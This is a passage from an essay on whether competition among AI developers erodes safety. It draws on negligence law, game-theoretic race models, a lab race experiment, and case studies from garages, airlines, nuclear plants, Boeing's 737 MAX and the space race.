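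A commenter called Dagon argued under Krueger's post that the line between accident and negligence is "always a bit political". Drawing it means deciding what would have happened if people had acted differently, which Dagon thinks is nearly impossible in real cases. Courts make such judgements all the time, but the Ford Pinto cases show how much they can vary. In one case, a jury awarded punitive damages of $125 million, which a judge reduced to $3.5 million. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over another fatal Pinto fire, amid publicity that the law professor Richard Epstein described at the time as accusing Ford of "undue haste". The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. The two verdicts give very different impressions of Ford, but they do not contradict each other, because the Indiana trial was mainly about whether Ford had done enough to recall the cars and required a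 higher standard of proof.

Judging an AI developer is likely to be even more contentious. In the Pinto case, there was a proposed federal standard, and engineers were expected to redesign and retest a car that failed. There is less agreement about how long a developer should test a new AI model. Claims that a company rushed its safety testing, like the one in the lawsuit over OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, therefore leave more room for argument about what a careful company would have done.

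States mostly escape this kind of law. They usually decide when people may sue them in their own courts, and foreign courts rarely judge their military decisions. If a government puts an untested AI system into its missile defences because it fears a rival, one can still call the decision reckless. But no court is likely to make it pay for the risk it imposes on other countries, and the audits that Critch and Russell recommend would require the government's permission.

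### Why so many make the same mistake

Fault also does not explain patterns across developers. If ten AI developers all shorten their tests in the same year, a court could find each of them negligent without explaining why all ten made the same mistake. Dagon suggested the term "inadequate equilibrium", meaning a bad situation that nobody can improve alone, for cases in which no single actor is negligent. But both descriptions fit the two developers in the Hand example, who are negligent and also trapped in a bad situation.

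Liability can change such a situation if it makes carelessness expensive enough, but ordinary compensation may not. Suppose that each of those two developers would have to pay for the whole $4 billion loss. Launching early would cost a developer $80 million in expected damages but save it the $50 million cost of a delay. The developer would also avoid losing $200 million in sales to a rival that launched early, or gain $200 million in sales from a rival that waited (treating sales as pure profit, for simplicity). Either way, it is $170 million better off taking the risk.

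The damages would have to be at least $12.5 billion to remove that advantage, because 2 percent of $12.5 billion is $250 million. Punitive damages could in principle make up the difference. The California Court of Appeal wrote that an award would deter a company if it affected the company's prices and so its competitive advantage. But the $3.5 million that Ford had to pay was less than a third of what it expected to save by delaying the changes to its fuel tanks, and about 0.05 percent of its net worth (the court's figure of .005 percent is an arithmetic error). Ford faced other lawsuits over the Pinto, so its total bill was higher. Even $12.5 billion in damages might not deter an AI developer, because it might go bankrupt long before paying that much.

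## Would one careful developer lower the risk? Models and experiments

The prospect of paying damages might persuade one developer to wait, but how much the public gains depends on what its rivals do next. Their response decides the result of the single-actor test, and disagreement about it is the main difference between the structural view and the others. Supporters of the structural view expect a less careful rival to take the developer's place, while people who blame a company's culture or its managers' recklessness tend to assume that better behaviour by that company would have helped.

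Researchers have built mathematical models of races and, more recently, paid people to play them as games, because nobody can rerun a real race with one company behaving better.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that others have since extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer of them.

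Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.4, its project has a 40 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of the winner's success to the losers depends on their enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. At enmity 0, a team does not care who succeeds; at 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as its own; and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

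Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without letting its rival overtake it. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the rival can match its score only by choosing *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth *s* − 0.2 to the rival, since that is its chance of success. Losing is worth 0.5 × *s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival then gets half. The rival has no reason to overtake once the two are equal:

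*s* − 0.2 = 0.5 × *s*, so *s* = 0.4

The same steps give the general rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here the chance of disaster is 60 percent. It would be 80 percent if the lead were only 0.1. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues do not give the losing team's safety level, but by the same reasoning it must be 0.2. The teams' scores are then equal, so the leader only just wins and would lose if it took any more care.

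### What happens when one team takes every precaution

*Racing to the Precipice* does not include the single-actor test, but its assumptions let us calculate the result. Suppose the leader raises its safety level from 0.4 to 1 and cannot reverse the decision.

If the rival does not notice, or notices too late, it stays at 0.2. The leader's good behaviour then lets this more reckless team win easily, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

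A rival that sees the change in time no longer needs to be so reckless, because it can win with any safety level below 0.8. Winning with a level just below 0.8 is worth almost 0.8 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so it overtakes. The chance of disaster falls to just over 20 percent.

| Who takes every precaution | Does the other team react? | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
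|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0.4 | 0.2 | Leader | 60% |
| Leader | No | 1 | 0.2 | Rival | 80% |
| Leader | Yes | 1 | Just under 0.8 | Rival | Just over 20% |
| Rival | No | 0.4 | 1 | Leader | 60% |
| Rival | Yes | 1 | 1 | Leader | 0% |

The result of the single-actor test therefore depends on how rivals react. In this race, one developer's care can remove most of the danger, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording, that the risk stays basically unchanged, does not cover the case where the risk increases.

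In the last row of the table, the trailing team can remove the danger completely, because the leader was cutting safety only to stay ahead of it. Both teams' expected payoffs would also rise, the leader's from 0.4 to 1 and the trailing team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

The rival has an incentive to break its promise to be careful, because once the leader has relaxed, the rival can cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win. A careful leader has a similar incentive to cut safety after its rival has overtaken it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium this way, each cutting safety a little in response to the other's last cut. The favourable rows of the table therefore depend on a commitment that rivals can see and that the careful team cannot quietly reverse.

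### Luck, and leaving the race

The 80 percent figure also depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, regard this as a strong assumption. In their own model of two states building a dangerous military technology, a higher score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

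e^(*m* × *k*₁) / (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂))

More luck in the race can reverse this result. A careful leader can then lower the risk even if its rival does not react, as long as it keeps a fair chance of finishing first. With the safety levels from the worked example, 0.4 and 0.2, and a decisiveness of 1, the scores are level. Each side wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent, the average of 60 and 80. If the leader now takes every precaution, it still wins about 35 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 52 percent. At a decisiveness of 5, it wins only about 5 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster rises to about 76 percent. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because states in a luckier race would choose different safety levels.

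Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. They find that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser's safety matters relative to the winner's. Safety then becomes a public good, which each state would like the other to provide.

A developer can also leave the race, and how much this lowers the risk depends on how many others remain. *Racing to the Precipice* gives a formula for the chance of disaster, averaged over the capabilities that teams might have. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the chance is 83 percent with five teams and 80 percent with four, so one departure lowers the risk by only three percentage points. With two teams it is 67 percent, and if one leaves, the other has no rival to beat and no reason to skimp on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed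 of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also find fragmentation harmful. In their model, splitting an industry into more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### What rivals know about each other

If a careful developer helps most when its rivals notice, openness could lower the risk, but it could also raise it, because a developer that can see its rival's precautions can often see how close the rival is too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result they call surprising. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas.

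| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When both teams' capabilities are public, risk-taking depends on the gap between them, and the leader takes risks if its rival is close. Neither reaction occurs if the teams know nothing about either capability, but such complete ignorance is hardly a workable policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state would have at least some idea of how to build the technology.

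The model gives no general answer about which of the last two columns is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that states that learn about each other may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety sharply to win. In their model, public information is the less dangerous of the two unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost settles it. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace.

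Secrecy can also lead a developer to race against a rival that is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues think American uncertainty about Germany's progress partly explains why the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. The worked example assumes that both teams know the lead is 0.2. If the true lead were 0.5 but the leader believed it was 0.2, the leader would needlessly accept a 60 percent chance of disaster. Correcting that one team's belief would make everyone safer.

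### When competition leaves safety intact

The models do not all predict a race to the bottom, and their exceptions help to show where the structural argument applies.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state cuts corners while it is behind, gambling for the advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a closer race is always at least as dangerous. It also complicates the advice to help the leader stay ahead, because a longer lead might discourage a rival or make it desperate.

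Stafford and his co-authors also warn about risk compensation. If states are avoiding the most dangerous versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer can tempt states to use them, which cancels part of the benefit or increases the overall danger. An AI company that published a cheap way to make powerful models safer could have this effect on its rivals, although a large enough improvement in safety would still help.

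A different exception arises when unsafe work mainly harms the developer who does it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most. A developer can always work safely, always work unsafely, or start safely and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe developers are faster, but they risk a setback that destroys their own gains.

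Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize for finishing is close and large. If the risk of a setback is *p*, two unsafe developers racing each other earn 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much per round as two safe ones. Developers as a group are therefore better off safe once *p* exceeds 33 percent. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one outright. In one race against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, while a safe developer wins only half a prize. Because of this threefold advantage, safe behaviour spreads only if 3 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which requires *p* to be above 78 percent.

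| Risk of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Developers need a rule to protect them from one another only in the middle row. If the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more than finishing first, and safe strategies can become dominant even at a risk of 60 percent.

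Under the same payoffs, one careful developer surrounded by unsafe rivals never wins the prize, so nobody has a reason to copy it. This is true even when the risk is 90 percent, but at that level safe behaviour becomes the more profitable strategy once about 18 percent of developers have adopted it. At 60 percent, it never becomes more profitable, however many developers adopt it. So in some races one careful developer makes no difference, but a minority of them could move the whole field to safe behaviour.

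Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can do harm where speed is worth the risk. That conclusion calls for caution because they measure social welfare by the average payoff in a population of developers. They report that their results hold when competitors share the losses from a setback. But a blackout or an epidemic mostly hurts people who are not competing, and counting their losses would shrink the range of cases in which haste is socially useful.

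### When a disaster would hurt every competitor

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a disaster that would destroy all developers can have no deterrent effect. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same for a firm whether it wins or loses the race, so only the prize affects its choice. For the same reason, leaders might deploy a dangerous system if a rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous one.

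The cost no longer cancels if the rival would build a safer AI, or if one firm's restraint would lead the other to wait.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from pausing to full speed, while safety research advances steadily in the background. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what that research can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Because each firm can respond to the other's speed, both can find it worthwhile to pause without a government requiring it.

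This works best if safety research is quick, the danger is high and the firms care about long-term profits. Firms that are level with each other pause only while they are not too far past the safe point; otherwise they race. Perpetual racing can also be an equilibrium, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Two firms in identical circumstances might therefore pause or race depending on what each expects of the other, and a single firm that changed those expectations could lower the risk a great deal.

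### People playing the race

All of these results depend on assumptions about how competitors respond to one another, which an experiment can test. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one that used a simplified race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company.

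In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned more money in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they were level. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

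Playing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race, though only players who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60 percent. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The experimenters added the 10 percent group after revising their model, and those players chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups.

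The earlier evolutionary model implies nearly the opposite. With a speed advantage of 1.5, its thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, so each of the three groups falls into a different row. Behaviour should therefore have changed sharply between 60 and 90 percent, and hardly at all between 10 and 60. The rules of the game may explain part of the discrepancy. In a race of nine rounds (the expected length), each Unsafe choice adds about 7 percentage points to the risk in the 60 percent group and 10 points in the 90 percent group. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize, which makes it tempting in both groups.

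The experimenters also ran exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance because they were not planned in advance. In these, players responded to their opponents' choices. In one version, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This is encouraging for a careful developer because it suggests that safe choices can spread as well as unsafe ones.

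But the finding is less solid than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered statistical model allows for lasting differences between pairs, since some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In that model, the opponent's last move has less than half as large an effect on someone who had just played Safe as it does in the comparable later analysis, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). The experimenters caution against reading the results as the causal effect of one move on the next.

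The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). A simpler analysis, which does not separate this situation from others, shows if anything a slight effect in the opposite direction.

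Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. Because losers never suffered setbacks, a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra money at no risk. The experimenters attribute Unsafe choices to a fear of falling behind, but players who had given up on winning could equally have made them.

### From participants to firms

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused anyone to choose Unsafe. Showing this would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held the competitive structure constant, yet they conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. The conclusion may be right, but its support comes mainly from the models.

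The game also leaves out the most worrying feature of corner-cutting by AI developers, which is that the harm falls on other people. A participant who chose Unsafe risked a few pounds of their own money. Some people who would take that risk would refuse to endanger strangers, while others might take more risks if somebody else bore the loss. Researchers could find out which reaction is more common by running an experiment in which a setback cost a third person money.

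Participants also decided alone and in minutes, whereas in a company the engineer who knows about a danger may be several levels below the manager who sets the launch date. The kind of organizational failure that investigators found at NASA cannot occur in a game with one person on each side, or in most of the models, because they treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker. Participants knew the exact odds of a setback and could watch their opponent's choices, but developers don't know the odds and usually don't know how much testing their rivals have done.

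Using AI systems instead of human players does not solve these problems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same two-company race and a version with more companies, and found that the models' strategies were more extreme than people's. An industry simulated with these models could therefore exaggerate how uniformly real developers would behave.

Laboratory races are better suited to testing the assumptions the formal models disagree on. To test whether one careful developer would lower the risk, the most useful experiment would pair each participant with a partner whom the experimenters had told to play Safe in every round. If participants also played Safe, that would count against the assumption that a careless rival always takes a careful developer's place. If they cut corners to win easily, the result would resemble the worked example, in which the careful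 leader loses the race and lowers the danger only as far as the winner has room to be safe.

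## Does competition erode safety in other industries?

Garages, airlines and power companies have competed for decades, and economists have used their records to study whether competition makes them less safe. The records also help test the structural and organizational views. Firms under the same competitive pressure should cut the same corners if pressure alone determines how much care they take, but should behave differently if the organization also matters.

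### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It found that failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, which could cost the garage thousands of dollars in lost repair work.

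Garages with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.07 percentage point higher pass rate, or 0.09 points after adjusting for the neighbourhood and the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each extra rival, garages passed about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

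Bennett and colleagues did not observe any cheating. They inferred it from where the effect was strongest.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars built 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | About 0 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |

A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets indicators that stay blank until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two blank indicators on older cars and only one on newer ones, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to shop around. New garages had the most to gain from pleasing customers, since 40 percent of them closed within a year.

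Some garages test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose. As expected, they were not more lenient where there were more garages nearby, but they were noticeably stricter. Competition does not explain this, so areas with many garages may differ in some way that the analysis missed.

Competition also made little difference at most garages. Of the garages with no rival nearby, 10.9 percent were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1 percent of those with at least one. Many garages therefore stayed strict even with a competitor nearby, which is hard to explain by competitive pressure alone.

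The closest parallel in AI is a company that tests models for developers and hopes they will hire it again. The result also applies to developers whose customers dislike a safeguard, for instance because it makes a model refuse harmless requests. It is weaker evidence about tests that customers never notice.

### Faster and worse protein structures

Scientists who race to publish first are competing for credit rather than customers, much like AI researchers competing for prestige. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A public database records when each team collected its data and how well its finished model fits that data, so Hill and Stein could measure speed and quality.

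They estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting, from what was known before the work began, how often other scientists would cite its structure. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that this reverses the usual assumption that people take more care over important work.

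Important proteins may have lower-quality structures partly because they are harder to model. Controlling for size and complexity reduced the estimated gap in quality by only 10 percent, but these measures can miss other sources of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins' potential rose, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the publicly funded groups may feel some competition too.

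A more direct test gave a weaker result. Structures that had been in a race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the others, a statistically insignificant difference. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the fear of a rival, and that the races visible afterwards are a poor measure of that fear. In a survey experiment that supports this explanation, they randomly varied how much competition scientists expected on a project. Those who expected more planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

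The study gives some support to both the structural and the organizational view. Hill and Stein found a broadly similar gap in quality when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless people choosing the important proteins cannot explain it. The same people took less care when they had more to lose by coming second. But the structural genomics groups show that an employer can change how much scientists lose by coming second. A government laboratory could copy these groups more easily than an AI company that has to raise money from investors.

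Later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost to haste, but this was expensive because improving a protein structure usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can fix a faulty model after release, but the fix does not undo harm the model has already caused.

### Airlines short of money

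Competition may also affect safety by leaving firms with less money to spend on it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect in the accident records of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Accidents are expensive, so if she had compared figures from the same year, losses caused by accidents could have looked like their cause.

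An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That comparison also makes it unlikely that the link exists only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

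The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, while the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that big airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, may watch them more closely.

Rose measured profits rather than competition. The best natural test of competition in her data came in 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes and let airlines compete much more freely. Accident risk did not rise afterwards. Competition could still have made particular airlines less safe by cutting their profits, but any such effect was too small to reverse the general improvement in safety.

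BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. A researcher named Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their targets. Each 10 percent of distance from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Rose's results would instead suggest that an airline far below its target is in more danger. Companies may be most tempted by a small saving when it could decide whether they meet their target. If so, an AI developer that has almost caught its rival may be more dangerous than one too far behind to catch up, as most of the race models also imply.

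Neither result transfers easily to the largest AI developers. Airlines have passengers, crews and insurers who can penalize an unsafe carrier, and a regulator that sets a minimum standard. An airline short of money can also cut maintenance unnoticed for a while, whereas the AI company with the least money may not have the most dangerous model. Rose's finding is more useful as a reason for regulators to look closely at smaller developers that are running out of cash.

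### Nuclear plants that may have become safer

When US states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, critics feared that nuclear plants would neglect safety to save money. Until then, utilities had run these plants and charged prices set by regulators, which largely covered their costs. The utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to earn their income in a competitive market. The other half stayed under the old rules, so the two groups make an unusually good comparison.

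*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how safety changed in the two groups, which removes any trend that affected all reactors alike. Safety at the reactors that had been sold did not get worse and seemed to improve. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Their workers were exposed to less radiation. The reactors meanwhile produced much more electricity, which might have been expected to cause more accidents.

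Hausman thinks the reason is that a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so every day it operates in a competitive market can be very profitable. A safety problem that shuts the plant down costs its owner those profits. The old utilities had less to lose because regulated prices covered their costs anyway. Competition therefore gave managers a stronger reason to maintain the plant properly.

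The improvement may be smaller than Hausman reported. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data on unplanned reactor shutdowns and corrected what they saw as errors in the method and the data. The effect became much weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, *Comment* (2019). Even Lei and Tsai did not find the feared decline in safety, though, and this matters more than the size of the improvement when judging the claim that competition always erodes safety.

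Hausman's caveats limit how far the result applies to AI. No one can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she assumed that plants with fewer small problems were also less likely to have a catastrophic one. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep running it for the profits. She warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to repair it.

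Other research suggests that competition can improve safety. In studies summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that broke the rules did worse in the market afterwards, but only if they faced competition. A plausible reason is that customers who dislike misconduct can leave only if they have a competitor to switch to. In New York, however, the customers who switched were leaving honest garages. A review of deregulated airlines, railways and British nuclear power, reported in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, found no evidence of widespread safety lapses.

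Competition therefore seems to reward whatever customers want and whatever protects a firm's income. It could make an AI developer more careful if an incident would quickly stop the developer from selling its model. But the developer's position is closer to that of the garages if the harm falls on strangers and sales continue.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Averages across hundreds of firms cannot show what happens inside a single firm. The best-documented recent case of a company making safety decisions while racing a rival is Boeing's development of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

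In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but decided to put larger engines on its existing 737, which would be quicker. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

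The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and blamed both Boeing and the FAA in its final report (2020). It found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Managers on the programme had a countdown clock in a conference room.

But Airbus did not force Boeing into several of the decisions in the report. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move from the older 737. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down anything new. In 2013, employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more training and closer scrutiny from regulators. Boeing later left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated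 MCAS failure and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis nevertheless assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

Different managers could have built the same aircraft to compete with the same rival and still made MCAS compare both sensors, limited how often it could act, and told pilots about it. Boeing made all three changes after the crashes. It had already used two sensors in an earlier version of MCAS on one of its military tankers. These measures might have taken some time and cost Boeing some money, including the discount to Southwest, but Boeing could still have competed.

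Airbus is an imperfect comparison because Boeing's managers faced more pressure and a harder engineering problem. Airbus was competing for the same customers and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster. But it had started first, and the A320 stood higher off the ground, so larger engines were easier to fit.

The FAA did not stop them either. It had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees, and 39 percent of those who responded to an internal survey in 2016 reported undue pressure. Hausman's explanation for safer nuclear plants would not apply with a regulator in this position.

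The discount to Southwest offers the case's most useful lesson for AI. A developer that promises a customer a fixed delivery date, or agrees to a penalty for delay, makes its safety work more expensive. Managers choose to make such promises, though competition may encourage them. Some of the engineering lessons do not apply to AI, because aircraft makers had established ways to check whether a single faulty sensor could bring down an airliner, and AI developers often lack comparable methods.

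### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

States can compete for prestige as companies compete for sales. In the 1960s, the United States was trying to land people on the Moon before the Soviet Union and before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the cabin of the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, and the hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to open even in good conditions.

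NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board found poorly protected wiring, large amounts of flammable material, and no adequate means of escape or rescue, but it never identified the exact source of the fire. It criticized the design and workmanship, and found that 113 significant engineering changes were still unfinished when the manufacturer, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

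The unfinished changes suggest haste, and a NASA review in 1965 had already criticized North American for delays, overspending and poor quality. But the Board's main findings concern overlooked hazards and do not show that anyone decided to accept a fire risk to beat the Soviets. Pure oxygen had worked in NASA's earlier spacecraft, so the case partly resembles the way NASA later got used to Challenger's faulty joints. In legal terms, the case looks more like negligence than recklessness.

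Less than three months later, the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov. All of the spacecraft's uncrewed test flights had gone seriously wrong, and one attempt had ended with a rocket catching fire on the launch pad. In orbit, a solar panel failed to open. Mission control brought Komarov home early, but his main parachute did not open properly, and he died on impact on 24 April. Historians have described political pressure for a success in the fiftieth year since the Russian Revolution. Some of the more dramatic stories about the flight are doubtful, but the failed test flights are well established, and launching a cosmonaut after them comes much closer to knowingly cutting corners.

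The two disasters happened within three months of each other in the same race, but involved different failings. Both countries then stopped flying people until October 1968. NASA used the time to replace the hatch, remove flammable material and change the cabin air used on the launch pad, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969. With hindsight, NASA had time to do much of this work before the fire.

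NASA could not have known that in 1966, because the Soviet programme was secret. An AI developer or government that is unsure how close its rival is would have the same difficulty. But the space race harmed astronauts and cosmonauts who had agreed to take risks for their country, and each disaster halted the programme responsible. An AI system that harmed people abroad might not slow its developer down.

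### A problem for each sector

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a fairly optimistic lesson from such histories in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that races to cut safety are an old problem, which societies have usually handled with rules for particular sectors. They think regulators of cars, medicine and finance should each deal with AI in their own field, because the risks and incentives differ so much between them. The evidence from garages and nuclear plants supports at least the claim that risks and incentives differ between sectors.

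They cite the self-driving car industry as their example of competition rewarding care. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has a good safety record and became the leading American robotaxi company, while less careful competitors dropped out. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, less than three years after the crash in Tempe. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after another vehicle hit a pedestrian and a Cruise car then struck her and dragged her along the road. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

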